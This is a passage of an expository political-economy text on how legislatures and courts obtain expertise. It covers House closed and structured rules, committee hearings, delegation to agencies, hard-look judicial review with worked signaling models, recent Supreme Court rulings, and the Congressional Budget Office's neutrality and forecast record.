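An outlying committee would be stronger evidence against informational theories if its members all leaned the same way, knew no more than their colleagues and had no informed opponents elsewhere in the legislature. The floor would then give up influence over policy without getting better information in return. None of these tests measured expertise, so they could not identify such a committee.

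## Statistical tests of amendment rules, hearings and delegation

If a chamber gives up its right to amend in return for expertise, closed rules should go mainly to committees that know their subject and whose aims are close to the chamber's. Krehbiel tested this in *Information and Legislative Organization*. Researchers cannot directly observe what a committee knows, so Krehbiel used indirect measures of specialization, such as seniority. Restrictive rules were more common for bills from committees that looked specialized or whose members had diverse preferences, and less common for bills from committees whose preferences were far from the chamber's.

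The case for the informational theory depends on positive coefficients for specialization and heterogeneity. The specialization coefficient is hard to interpret because long-serving members usually have more influence as well as more knowledge, and a senior chairman might get a closed rule as a favor.

### The Rules Committee's own preferences

According to the House Rules Committee's *About the Committee on Rules*, the Speaker uses the committee to keep control of the floor, and the majority party has held nine of the committee's 13 seats since the late 1970s. In *Procedural Choice and the House Committee on Rules* (1996), Dion and Huber argue that such a committee uses restrictive rules to get policies away from the chamber's center.

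The Rules Committee can gain from a closed rule even if everyone knows the state and so has nothing to learn. Suppose the floor wants an outcome of 0, the status quo gives −0.4, and both the Rules Committee and the committee that wrote the bill want 0.3. Under an open rule, the floor would amend the bill to get 0. Under a closed rule, it accepts 0.3 because that is closer to 0 than −0.4 is, so the Rules Committee gets the outcome it wants.

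The relevant coefficients for this account are those on the Rules Committee's preferences. Dion and Huber found that these preferences helped explain which bills got restrictive rules between 1975 and 1984. Krehbiel replied in *Restrictive Rules Reconsidered* (1997) that the evidence did not establish that the rules produced noncentrist policies. Showing that the Rules Committee's views affect its choice of rule is easier than showing that the resulting law is further from the median member's ideal. In the example, the median member could also vote down the closed rule and wait for an open one, so the partisan account needs a reason why majority-party members don't do this.

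Barbara Sinclair found support for the partisan explanation: restrictive rules went especially to bills that had split a committee along party lines or that party leaders had worked on. But a committee whose Democrats and Republicans are at opposite extremes is also heterogeneous in Krehbiel's sense, so the same bill can sometimes be evidence for both the partisan and informational explanations.

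Votes on the rules don't clearly distinguish partisan from informational theories either. In 2013 and 2014 the House typically adopted special orders by around 226 votes to 191, close to a party-line split, and Gilligan and Krehbiel's model predicts something similar. If a committee has a bias of 0.1 and specializes under both open and closed rules, the closed rule reduces every member's informational loss by 0.0255 but raises the average outcome by 0.1. Members whose ideal outcome is more than about 0.08 below the floor median's lose more from this shift than they gain from the information, so they should vote against the rule. If most minority-party members are that far below the median, they will oppose a rule that helps the median member.

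### Biased sponsors and closed rules

Ambrus, Sándor and You (2012), in *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation*, tested the model in which a committee gets information from a lobbyist and the closed rule is best unless the lobbyist's bias is large. They could not observe the lobbyists, so they treated each bill's sponsor as the informed party. Their main sample contains 541 votes on passing bills from 2001 to 2010. They measured a sponsor's bias as the distance between the sponsor's NOMINATE score and the majority leader's.

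In Ambrus and colleagues' simplest regression, the coefficient on the sponsor's bias is −0.539, with a standard error of 0.190. A sponsor 0.1 further from the majority leader was about 5 percentage points less likely to get a closed rule, as the model predicts. But the sponsor's bias explains less than 4% of the variation in rules. When they compared only bills from the same committee, and allowed for differences between Congresses, the coefficient shrank to −0.139 and was no longer statistically significant. They argue that most committees get much the same kind of rule throughout a Congress, which leaves little variation to compare. If so, the main result comes from differences between committees, which could have many other causes. The coefficient also lost significance when they used the Speaker's score for the floor's position, and was about zero when they used ratings from the group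 Americans for Democratic Action.

Using the majority leader to represent the floor is a more basic problem, because the theory concerns the median member. Tom DeLay, the Republican leader for two of the five Congresses, scored further to the right than all but one of the committee chairs in those Congresses. An "unbiased" sponsor in this study is someone who agrees with the majority party's leader, and a partisan theorist would also expect the leadership to protect that sponsor's bills. Ambrus and colleagues also counted structured rules, which list the amendments members may offer, as closed.

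Their evidence on the choice of committee is firmer. When the House referred a bill to several committees, the one with primary responsibility was closest to the sponsor in 128 of 175 cases, or 73%. There were slightly more than three candidates on average, so a random choice would pick the closest about a third of the time. The relationship held under the changes that eliminated the result for rules. It fits the model's prediction that a mildly biased informant should deal with a like-minded committee. A simpler explanation is that members often sponsor bills in their own committee's field, and when a chair is the sponsor the distance is zero by definition.

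### The end of the open rule

All these studies depend on some bills getting open rules and others getting restrictive ones, and that variation has almost disappeared. Ambrus and colleagues cite counts by Stanley Bach and Steven Smith in which the share of special rules that limited amendments rose from 15.7% in 1975–76 to 44.6% in 1985–86. In the table, the figures up to 2014 come from the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Special Rules Providing for the Original Consideration of Legislation in the House* (2019), and those for 2023–24 come from the House Rules Committee's official survey of its activities. "Open" includes rules that only set a time limit or require members to publish amendments in advance. "Structured" includes rules that allow a single amendment.

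| Congress | Open | Structured | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–94 | 44% | 47% | 9% |
| 1995–96 | 58% | 28% | 14% |
| 2005–06 | 19% | 49% | 32% |
| 2009–10 | 0% | 66% | 34% |
| 2013–14 | 8% | 44% | 48% |
| 2023–24 | Under 1% | 42% | 58% |

The House last used a fully open rule in 2014, according to Bloomberg Government's *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members' Power to Change Bills* (2026). In 2025, the Rules Committee barred all amendments to about 84% of the measures it sent to the floor.

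The informational theory could in principle explain near-universal restrictions on amendments, since a floor facing moderate committees should always prefer the closed rule, but only if committees were writing the bills. In 2013–14, 47 of the 72 closed rules were for bills that no committee had reported. The Bipartisan Policy Center's counts imply that 87% of unreported bills got a closed rule, compared with 26% of reported ones. Without 19 narrow measures from the October 2013 government shutdown, the first figure is still 80%. In 2005–06, the corresponding figures were 82% and 13%. By Wolfensberger's count, the share of bills that reached the floor without a committee report rose from 27% in 2005–06 to 47% in 2021–22.

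A bill that no committee reported can still draw on a committee's expertise. In June 2013, the House rejected a farm bill from the Agriculture Committee after considering it under a structured rule that allowed 103 amendments. Three weeks later, it considered a new farm bill under a closed rule. No committee had reported the new version, but much of its text came from the Agriculture Committee's earlier work. Leaders had removed the food-aid provisions to win over enough Republicans, so the closed rule protected a party bargain as well as the committee's expertise.

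The House has also become less able to match the rule to the bill. Through 2010, it nearly always voted on a separate special order for each major measure, according to LegBranch's *How the House Rules Committee started multitasking*. In 2023–24, 67 special orders covered 182 bills and resolutions. A majority can still reject a special order, as the House did with six of the 67, but members who dislike the treatment of one bill may have to vote down an order that also covers several others.

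The partisan account fits this period better. Restriction increased under both parties, and Virginia Foxx, who chairs the Rules Committee, has attributed it to the majority's narrow margin. Lack of time is probably another cause, since members submitted about 2,000 amendments in 2011–12 and more than 8,600 in 2023–24. Neither reason has much to do with rewarding committees for research. Casey Burgat, a political scientist interviewed by Bloomberg Government, thinks control by leaders reduces committees' incentive to invest in policymaking. Gilligan and Krehbiel expected closed rules to have the opposite effect, but his view makes sense if party leaders, not the committee, decide the content of the protected bill.

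### Whom committees ask for information

Hearings show more directly how committees look for information. Ban, Park and You assembled records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018 for *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), and extended this work in their book *Hearings on the Hill*. Federal agency officials made up 25% of the witnesses, and university and think tank researchers made up 8%. House committees heard 29,665 witnesses in 1977–78. The number of witnesses across Congress has since fallen to about a fifth of its late-1970s peak.

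To see which witnesses offered analysis, Ban and colleagues counted words associated with reasoning and information in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. Agency officials and researchers used the highest proportion of such words, and private citizens and religious groups the lowest. The difference between officials and citizens was small, about 32 words in a typical testimony of 1,923. The measure also can't distinguish good analysis from bad. A witness who misleads a committee in technical language scores as well as an honest one, because the transcript doesn't record what the witness knew.

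Committees called relatively more officials and researchers to hearings that had no bill attached, and relatively more labor unions, trade associations and membership groups to hearings on a specific bill. Ban and colleagues infer that committees use hearings without a bill to learn about a problem, and hearings on a bill to find out who will support it and to build a case for it. If so, a count of all hearings overstates how much research a committee has done.

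Party control also affects the choice of witnesses. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of witnesses who were agency officials was 2.6 percentage points lower, while the share of researchers was 2 points higher and the share from within Congress, including its support agencies, was about 1 point higher. The drop in officials was concentrated on issues the president had emphasized in State of the Union addresses. Cheap-talk models predict this substitution, because a committee can believe less of what an official says when their aims are further apart. But a majority that treats hearings as publicity would also avoid giving the president's officials a platform, especially on issues the president has emphasized. Officials can brief committee staff in private, so their absence from a hearing doesn't show that the committee has stopped consulting them.

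The share of witnesses who were officials or researchers did not differ detectably between Democratic and Republican Houses, but Democratic majorities called more witnesses from unions and fewer from trade associations. Testing whether committees mainly invite allies would require knowing each witness's preferences. Ban and colleagues chose not to estimate these from campaign donations, because organizations that donate are more conservative than those that don't, and organizations of the same type often disagree.

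In 1995 the new Republican majority abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised congressional committees on science. The House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee had relied on it most. After it closed, the share of researchers among their witnesses fell by at least 24% relative to other committees. This suggests that the office's staff had helped committees find and understand outside experts, so losing the office made those experts harder to use. However, the estimate depends on only two committees. House leaders also cut committee staff that year, and either committee could have changed its agenda under its new chairman.

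### How much discretion laws grant

The theory of delegation predicts that Congress will give agencies more discretion when it is less certain about policy, and less discretion when it disagrees with the executive. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) tested this on 257 important laws from 1947 to 1992. Epstein and O'Halloran used summaries in *Congressional Quarterly* to calculate the share of each law's main provisions that gave the executive some discretion. They then reduced this share according to how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law imposed, such as spending limits, public hearings and reports to Congress.

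For example, if 12 of a law's 40 provisions delegate authority, the share is 0.30. If the law also contains seven of the 14 kinds of constraint, its score is half that, or 0.15. The average score was 0.18. Twenty-five laws scored zero, many of them on taxes, Social Security or the minimum wage. Laws on defense, health and the environment tended to score high.

As predicted, scores were lower under divided government, by 0.04, which is more than a fifth of the average. Also as predicted, they were higher for laws from committees that held more hearings, which Epstein and O'Halloran take as a sign that a subject requires more information. Congress also delegated more when the majority-party members of the reporting committee were more extreme than their party. The Agriculture Committee, for example, was an outlier whose laws gave agencies considerable discretion. A chamber that distrusts a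 committee can apparently leave the details to an agency instead, so an extreme committee does the chamber less harm than the tests of committee membership might suggest.

The estimate for divided government has a *t*-statistic of about −3, but this probably overstates its precision. The regression treats each law as a separate observation, but party control hardly ever changes within a Congress, and the data cover only 23 Congresses. Discretion was high in the 1960s, when the Democrats controlled both branches, and low in the 1980s, when control was split. Anything else that changed between those decades could produce a similar coefficient. Discretion was also low under Jimmy Carter, even though his party controlled both chambers. Divided government may also affect which laws pass, because a bill then needs the agreement of people who want different things.

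The number of hearings reflects what a committee chose to investigate or publicize, and Epstein and O'Halloran had no measure of what the agencies knew. The result for hearings could also have a political explanation, which they give alongside the informational one. Congress may keep control of taxes because tax breaks are valuable to its members, and delegate airline safety because it would get little credit for success and much of the blame for a crash. The coefficients don't distinguish between the two explanations or show whether agencies used their discretion to make better-informed policy.

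In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan compared Medicaid laws across the American states and labor laws across parliamentary democracies, using a law's length to measure how tightly it constrained the executive. In the states, disagreement between the legislature and the governor led to longer laws mainly where legislators had the resources to write them. In the parliamentary democracies, coalition and minority governments, whose ministers are harder for any one party to trust, tended to produce longer laws than single-party majorities did.

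Length is a rough measure, because a long law can list many powers as well as many limits. But comparing laws on the same subject makes it less likely that the results merely reflect differences between subjects such as taxes and defense. The importance of legislative resources also points to a gap in the standard delegation model, which assumes that the floor can set the best cap without using any resources. A real legislature needs some expertise of its own to write a limit that will bind an agency in the right circumstances, so the legislatures that most need outside expertise may be the least able to control the agencies that provide it.

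## Courts that require agencies to give reasons

A legislature that can't write a precise limit for an agency can instead make the agency justify its decisions to a judge. The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 does this. An agency that wants to issue a rule usually has to publish a proposal, invite written public comments, and explain the basis and purpose of the final rule, a procedure called notice and comment. People harmed by the rule can then sue, and a court must strike it down if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

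Most judges know less about lead poisoning or car safety than the agency does, so it isn't obvious what they can learn from its explanation of a rule. For a long time, courts rarely asked for one. *The Brave New World of Administrative Law* (Wildermuth 2026) describes a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court upheld Oregon's standards for fruit containers because the justices could think of plausible reasons for them. In the late 1960s, judges on the D.C. Circuit, an influential federal appeals court, began to demand much more detail about an agency's facts and reasoning, as concern grew that industries had captured their regulators. Under this approach, called hard-look review, a court strikes down a rule if the agency has not adequately explained it.

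### The seatbelt case

The Supreme Court endorsed hard-look review in a dispute over passive restraints, which protect people in a crash without any action on their part. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seatbelts, and its safety agency, NHTSA, estimated that such devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under a new administration, NHTSA rescinded the order before it took effect. It had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%. Owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer count on a safety benefit large enough to justify a cost of about $1 billion.

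Insurers sued. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, wrote that an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to the choice it made. Its decision is normally arbitrary if it did any of the following:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- ignored an important aspect of the problem
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence
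- reached a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise.

Judges may not substitute their judgment for the agency's or supply reasons the agency did not give. Courts apply the same test when an agency repeals a rule as when it adopts one.

The justices first considered airbags. If people were going to detach their belts, the obvious response was to require airbags, which NHTSA still believed were effective. NHTSA did not discuss that option at all in its statement. The carmakers' lawyers argued against it in court, for example because airbags were hard to fit in small cars, but the justices refused to consider reasons that NHTSA had not given. All nine agreed on this point.

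They also agreed that NHTSA should have explained why it rejected nondetachable belts. It had dismissed them along with the ignition interlock, an unpopular device that stopped a car from starting until people fastened their belts. But these belts don't stop anyone from driving, and NHTSA had earlier found their emergency release safe.

The justices split five to four over detachable belts. Surveys had found that people with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as people with manual ones. NHTSA discounted the surveys because the cars had interlocks and their owners were not typical drivers, and the majority accepted this as an expert judgment. But it held that NHTSA had overlooked inertia. Someone who only sometimes wears a manual belt has to fasten it each time, whereas an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it. The four dissenters thought NHTSA had explained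 this part of its decision well enough.

The Court ordered NHTSA to reconsider the requirement but did not order the agency to restore it. According to a later Justice Department brief, the Secretary of Transportation then required passive restraints in all new cars, with a phase-in starting in September 1986.

The justices didn't need engineering knowledge to notice that NHTSA had said nothing about airbags. They also had help from insurers, who knew the subject and had a reason to look for gaps. An agency's explanation is more informative than cheap talk because informed opponents can check parts of it. But judges can't always follow the argument between the two sides. When the D.C. Circuit upheld a limit on workers' exposure to lead in 1980, it described some of the issues as combining "esoteric medical principles with highly theoretical mathematical analyses".

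### What a judge can learn from effort alone

In *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, Stephenson (2006) argues that an agency's explanation of a rule can be useful even to a judge who doesn't understand any of it. A thorough explanation takes staff and time that the agency could use elsewhere, so the agency will produce one only if it values the rule highly. If the judge and the agency want broadly similar things, a rule the agency values highly is also more likely to be acceptable to the judge.

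Suppose the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposes a limit on a workplace pollutant. The rule will save either 8 or 20 lives a year, with equal probability, and only OSHA knows which. OSHA thinks the rule is worth its cost to the economy if it saves more than 6 lives a year. The court wants it to save at least 15. Without more information, the court expects the rule to save 14 lives a year and strikes it down.

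Now suppose a thorough explanation takes so much effort that OSHA would write one only for a rule that saves at least 3 lives more than OSHA's minimum. The low-value rule saves only 2 more than the minimum, so OSHA would rather drop it than explain it. The high-value rule saves 14 more, so OSHA writes the explanation. The court can tell from the effort alone that the rule will save 20 lives, and it upholds it.

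The court could tell the two rules apart in this way as long as OSHA counted the work of writing the document as equal to a loss of between 2 and 14 lives. If OSHA counted it as a loss of only 1, it would write the document for either rule and the court would learn nothing, so OSHA would have to produce something more elaborate. Stephenson concludes that an agency gains no lasting advantage in court from getting better at writing explanations, because judges come to expect more from it.

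In one of Stephenson's examples, a rule could save from 0 to 20 lives. OSHA wants the rule if it saves at least 12, and the court will uphold it only if it expects at least 18. If OSHA proposes the rule, the court can infer that it will save between 12 and 20 lives, or 16 on average, which isn't enough. If OSHA also makes an effort that it would make only if the rule saved at least 4 more lives than its minimum, the range narrows to between 16 and 20. The average rises to 18, so the court upholds the rule.

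However, the court gains nothing from this arrangement. The rules it upholds are, on average, only just good enough, so it would do equally well by striking them all down. It would do better if it could insist on effort worth 6 lives, because OSHA would then bring only rules that save at least 18. But once the court sees effort worth 4 lives, it has no reason to reject the rule. Like the floor under the closed rule, the court would benefit from being able to commit itself in advance. Precedents that oblige judges to demand a thorough record might help it do so.

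The theory also requires the court and the agency to share some goals. Stephenson considers a case in which OSHA cares about political benefits that the court thinks are irrelevant. Suppose these benefits are worth anything from 0 to 20 lives to OSHA, independently of the lives the rule saves. If the court can infer from OSHA's effort that the lives saved and the political benefits total at least 30, it should expect the rule to save about 16.7 lives, compared with 10 without that information. The signal is less precise but still useful, though the court would learn nothing from it if OSHA cared only about politics.

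The seatbelt case doesn't fit this theory very well. A few paragraphs on airbags would have added little work to a rulemaking that had already run to about 60 notices, and the justices wanted them for their content. Stephenson deliberately exaggerates in assuming that judges learn nothing from the content, to isolate the effect of the agency's effort. The theory is most plausible for technical disputes like the one over lead, where the D.C. Circuit remarked on how voluminous and detailed OSHA's evidence was.

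### Effort that the court can't see

In the signaling model, writing the explanation does nothing to improve the rule. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, assume instead that an agency can improve a rule through two kinds of effort, only one of which the court can observe. For example, judges can see a longer written analysis but not informal talks with plant managers about what would work. The court can only accept or reject the rule, and it has to judge the rule's quality from the visible effort.

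Suppose a rule's quality is 4√*v* + 4√*h*, where *v* is the agency's visible effort and *h* its hidden effort, and the cost to the agency is (*v* + *h*)²/2. Without review, the agency chooses one unit of each, which gives a quality of 8 at a cost of 2. A court that values the status quo at more than 8 will demand more visible effort before it upholds the rule.

| Court's value for the status quo | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Quality of the rule | Quality if the agency split the same effort evenly | Agency's payoff after costs |
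|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 8.7 | 2 | 0.59 | 8.7 | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| 9.3 | 3 | 0.36 | 9.3 | 10.4 | 3.7 |
| 9.9 | 4 | 0.22 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 1.0 |

As the court demands more analysis, the agency spends less time on the conversations. The rule still improves because the agency's total effort rises, but it improves less than it could have with the same extra effort. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson prove that this happens whenever review forces an agency to do more visible work than it would have chosen, provided that one kind of effort doesn't affect the value of the other too strongly.

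Review can also stop a rule. If the agency values the status quo at 4, it will give up on the rule once the court's threshold rises above about 9.2. It may give up even though both the agency and the court would prefer a rule made with the same total effort divided better.

Whether a strict court is good for society depends on what is wrong with the agency. If the agency is merely lazy, it values the status quo at 4, as society does, and society loses only officials' leisure when they put in more effort. Society then does best with a court much more skeptical of regulation than society is. The ideal court in this example values the status quo at 9.2, because a court with that value gets the best rule the agency is willing to produce. A slightly stricter court would leave society with no rule.

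The conclusion changes if the agency works hard enough but is too fond of regulation. Suppose society agrees with a court that values the status quo at 8.7, and the agency's effort uses resources that society could have used elsewhere. After subtracting that loss, society gets 5.4 from the rule that survives review, 6 from the rule the agency would have written without review, and 8.7 from no rule at all. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson show that in such cases review is never better than both banning the regulation and leaving the agency alone. This seriously limits the usual defense of judicial review as a cure for biased agencies, although the result depends on the assumption that the court learns about quality only through effort.

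The distortion hurts the agency too, so it has no reason to hide its work. If the court could see both kinds of effort, the agency could reach a quality of 8.7 at a cost of about 2.8 instead of 3.4. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson therefore favor giving reviewers more expertise, or making it easier for agencies to show their work, over rules that compel disclosure.

### When a costly or biased check improves expertise

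Review may also affect how much an agency learns before it acts. A duty to explain rules can encourage research if it is modest but discourage it if it is heavy. Suppose a rule is equally likely to bring the agency a gain of 10 or a loss of 6. If issuing rules takes no effort, the agency would issue this one without research and gain 2 on average. Research would let it avoid the bad rule, which is worth 3. If explaining any rule takes effort equivalent to a loss of 2, research is worth 4, because it also saves the agency from explaining bad rules. If the effort is equivalent to a loss of 6, the agency wouldn't issue the rule without research anyway, and research is worth only 2.

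A reviewer who dislikes regulation can have a similar effect without imposing any cost of explanation. If the reviewer would gain only 6 from a good rule and lose 10 from a bad one, they will block the rule unless they can see that the agency has done the research. The agency will then spend up to 5 on research instead of 3. An agency that favors the rule more, gaining 12 if it is good and losing 4 if it is bad, would spend up to 6 under the same reviewer but only 2 without one.

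This gives a president some reason to combine enthusiastic agencies with a skeptical reviewer. The White House already has a reviewer, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which can send major rules back to the agencies. The argument works only if the reviewer can tell real research from a report written to look like it.

### Does review delay or deter rules?

Critics say that hard-look review has made rulemaking so slow and expensive that agencies avoid it, an effect they call ossification. One of their main examples is a single OSHA rule that set exposure limits for 428 workplace air contaminants. An appeals court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not quantified or explained the risk from each substance. The judges acknowledged that OSHA lacked the resources for 428 detailed analyses, but held that the law required them. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that NHTSA,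 too, had shifted from writing safety standards to recalling defective cars, which was easier to defend in court.

If Stephenson is right, some deterrence is desirable. In the example with thresholds of 12 and 18 lives, OSHA no longer proposes rules that would save between 12 and 16 lives, all of which the court would have opposed. But a court can't deter only bad rules if the effort of explaining a rule has little to do with how many lives it saves and depends instead on, for instance, how many substances it covers.

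The evidence doesn't support the strongest version of the ossification thesis. Rossi, in *Redeeming Judicial Review* (1994), surveyed decisions by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and found some support for a weak version, but rejected the claim that review had paralyzed the agency. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee measured how many rules the Interior Department issued between 1950 and 1990 and how long they took, and found little sign of serious ossification. One department's record doesn't show whether the same is true of agencies such as OSHA, whose rules impose large costs on industries that can afford to sue.

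Agencies also do fairly well in court. Stephenson reports that significant rules survive hard-look review more often than not, and cites studies by William Jordan and Patricia Wald suggesting that losing in court rarely stops an agency from achieving its main goals. But those studies cover only rules that courts sent back, so, as Jordan acknowledges, they can't measure how many rules agencies never proposed or how many months staff spent on explanations to avoid losing.

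Agencies' success rates in court are also a poor measure of how strict the courts are. In Stephenson's model, a more hostile court doesn't necessarily strike down more rules, because agencies respond by writing better explanations and proposing fewer rules. If everyone were perfectly informed, agencies would never lose unless they wanted to. Agencies could therefore win most of their cases whether review is lenient or very demanding.

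Critics also doubt that judges apply the test evenly. A 1997 study by Richard Revesz of 250 D.C. Circuit decisions found that ideology influenced judges' votes on environmental regulation, and Wildermuth describes the debate over it. The models can accommodate this finding because they assume that judges have policy preferences. But an agency that doesn't know which judges it will face can't tell how much explanation is enough, so it may write too much or too little for the panel it gets.

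In *Thin Rationality Review*, Gersen and Vermeule argue that courts should apply a far less demanding test to agencies' explanations. This would save agencies time but would also weaken both reasons for expecting the explanations to be informative, because agencies would put less effort into them and opponents would have fewer claims to check.

### Deference on law and scrutiny of reasons

A court that reviews a rule decides what the statute allows and whether the agency had adequate reasons for its choice. From 1984 to 2024, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended this practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

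After *Loper Bright*, courts still defer to an agency's policy choices. If Congress lets a department set a farm subsidy up to a maximum, judges now decide for themselves what maximum the statute sets, but they review the department's choice of a subsidy below it only for arbitrariness. Wildermuth thinks *Loper Bright* therefore changed little for many rules, because Congress often sets general limits and explicitly leaves the details to an agency. Bolinder (2026) argues that courts must be highly deferential when they review an agency's reasons, but must not use that deference to revive *Chevron* under another name.

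When a court rejects an agency's reasons, the agency can often write better ones and try again, but no explanation will help if the statute doesn't give it the power to act. The duty to explain can therefore draw out an agency's expertise only on questions that the law leaves open.

The Supreme Court's recent decisions vary in how much explanation they require from agencies. *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) concerned a single plan to cut air pollution in 23 states. *Summer 2026 Update* (Hickman, Pierce and Walker 2026) recounts that commenters had warned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that its cost-effectiveness calculations assumed all 23 would take part. The agency responded by adding a provision that kept the plan in force for the remaining states if some dropped out. Five justices blocked enforcement while the case continued because the EPA hadn't explained why the plan would still make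 sense with fewer states.

Justice Barrett's dissent, which three other justices joined, pointed out that the majority had no evidence that a different group of states would have changed the emissions limits, which the EPA seemed to have based on nationwide data for whole industries. This objection is stronger here than in the seatbelt case, where NHTSA ignored an option it believed would save lives. If a court can block a rule over an unanswered comment that may not matter, agencies have good reason to spend time answering comments instead of improving the rule.

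In 2025 the Court was more lenient in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion*, which arose from applications by more than 500 companies to sell some 6.5 million e-cigarette products. The Food and Drug Administration had told manufacturers that it would not require long-term studies, but then rejected flavored products for lack of a randomized trial, a study that followed users over time, or similarly robust evidence. An agency that changes its position must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. The justices unanimously sided with the agency because they considered its earlier guidance vague rather than inconsistent with the rejections. A drawback of this approach is that agencies can reduce what they must explain later by committing to less in advance.

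*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, also from 2025, concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah. Agencies must study the environmental effects of such projects before approving them, and this study ran to more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit still found it inadequate because it did not fully consider separate projects that the railway might encourage, such as new oil wells. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, as ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) reports, and held that the lower court had not deferred enough to the agency. Farella Braun + Martel's *Reason Rules in Seven County SCOTUS Decision* quotes the Court as saying that judges "should not micromanage" an agency's choices about the depth and length of such a study. Even a flawed study does not always require a court to cancel the project, according to Perkins Coie's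 *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

Several important rulings of 2026 have been about what officials have the power to do, rather than the reasons they give. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court held that a law on economic emergencies does not authorize the president to impose tariffs. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it overruled a 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal. The second ruling doesn't change how courts test an agency's reasons, but it should bring the agencies' aims closer to the president's. In the terms of the delegation models, this makes the agencies closer allies of the president and more biased from the point of view of a Congress that disagrees with the president.

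Congress can also stop courts from reviewing an agency's reasons. On November 9, 2026, the Supreme Court suspended an order against the Homeland Security secretary, who had waived environmental laws under an immigration statute. Chagnon, Flynn and colleagues (2026) explain that the statute limits which claims judges may hear, and that the Court thought the lower court probably had no power to hear this one. When a statute prevents anyone from challenging an agency's reasoning in court, the agency has much less to gain from explaining itself carefully.

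## The Congressional Budget Office as a neutral source of estimates

Until the 1970s, Congress depended on the executive branch for its budget figures. After President Nixon refused to spend money that Congress had appropriated, Congress wanted its own figures, as an interview in Statecraft's *How to Forecast the American Budget* recounts. In 1974, Congress passed a law that restricted such refusals and created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO).

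The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate appoint CBO's director for a four-year term, after hearing from the two budget committees. The law requires them to choose without regard to party. Either chamber can dismiss the director by a simple resolution.

*An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* describes CBO's baseline as a ten-year projection that assumes current tax and spending laws will generally stay in place. A score is an estimate of how much a bill would change spending, revenue and the deficit compared with the baseline. The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) supply the official estimates for taxes.

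Budget rules give the CBO's cost estimates their force. Most major bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, but a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority if it meets certain budget conditions. One of them, the Byrd rule, lets a senator object to provisions that would add to deficits after the years the bill's budget covers, and overriding the objection takes 60 votes.

A separate pay-as-you-go law can turn estimates into automatic spending cuts. As CBO (2025) explains, the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) averages a law's effect on deficits over five years and over ten, and the annual cuts equal the larger average. If a law adds $3.4 trillion to deficits over a decade, the cuts would be roughly $340 billion a year. In practice, Congress has canceled such cuts before they took effect.

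### Why two parties might want an adviser loyal to neither

Suppose two parties have to compromise on the farm subsidy. One wants farm income 0.1 above the old target and the other wants it 0.1 below, and they settle on the old target. An adviser loyal to the first party has a bias of 0.1 relative to the compromise, so it can credibly report only whether the state is below or above 0.3. Each party then loses 0.0308 from poor information and 0.01 because the compromise isn't its ideal.

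An adviser with no stake in the subsidy can report the state exactly, and each party loses only 0.01. Even the first party does better with this adviser than with its own loyalist. Private briefings from the loyalist wouldn't help that party, because it would then have to persuade the other side and would face the same disbelief.

The case for a neutral budget office is weaker when one party can pass a bill alone, because that party doesn't have to persuade its opponents. A neutral estimate may mainly give them something to quote against the bill. A majority might still keep the CBO because it expects to be in the minority later. Congress could instead hear from advisers with opposite biases, but then it would have to work out what their disagreement meant.

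Like the slackers in Gailmard and Patty's model, an adviser with no stake in the policy has no reason to invest in expertise. A neutral office therefore needs either rewards for accuracy or staff who care about it.

### What keeps the office neutral

Answering to both chambers helps keep the CBO neutral when different parties control them. In 2019 a Democratic Speaker and a Republican president pro tempore appointed Phillip Swagel, who had worked in George W. Bush's Treasury Department, as director. In 2023 a Republican Speaker and a Democratic president pro tempore reappointed him. When one party holds both chambers, the procedure allows it to choose a loyalist, and only the expectation that the other party would do the same discourages it.

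CBO makes no policy recommendations, so members have less reason to suspect that it shaped an estimate to support a conclusion. It also publishes many of its methods. In a paper on the 2025 reconciliation law, CBO (2026) explained its methods and discussed the uncertainty of its estimates.

Every year CBO compares its budget projections with actual results and publishes the data. The comparison gives its economists a reputation to protect, but it tests baselines better than scores. Most bills that CBO scores never become law, and when one does, nobody can observe what the deficit would have been without it. Errors in the scores of enacted laws do affect the annual comparison, but they are mixed with errors from the economic forecast and other sources.

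### How accurate are the forecasts?

In *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2025*, CBO (2026) reports that its June 2024 projection for 2025 was 6% too low for revenue and 2% too low for spending, after adjusting for new laws. In past years, the average miss in either direction was about 6% for revenue and 3% for spending. CBO overestimated the 2025 deficit by 0.7% of GDP, compared with an average miss of 1.1%.

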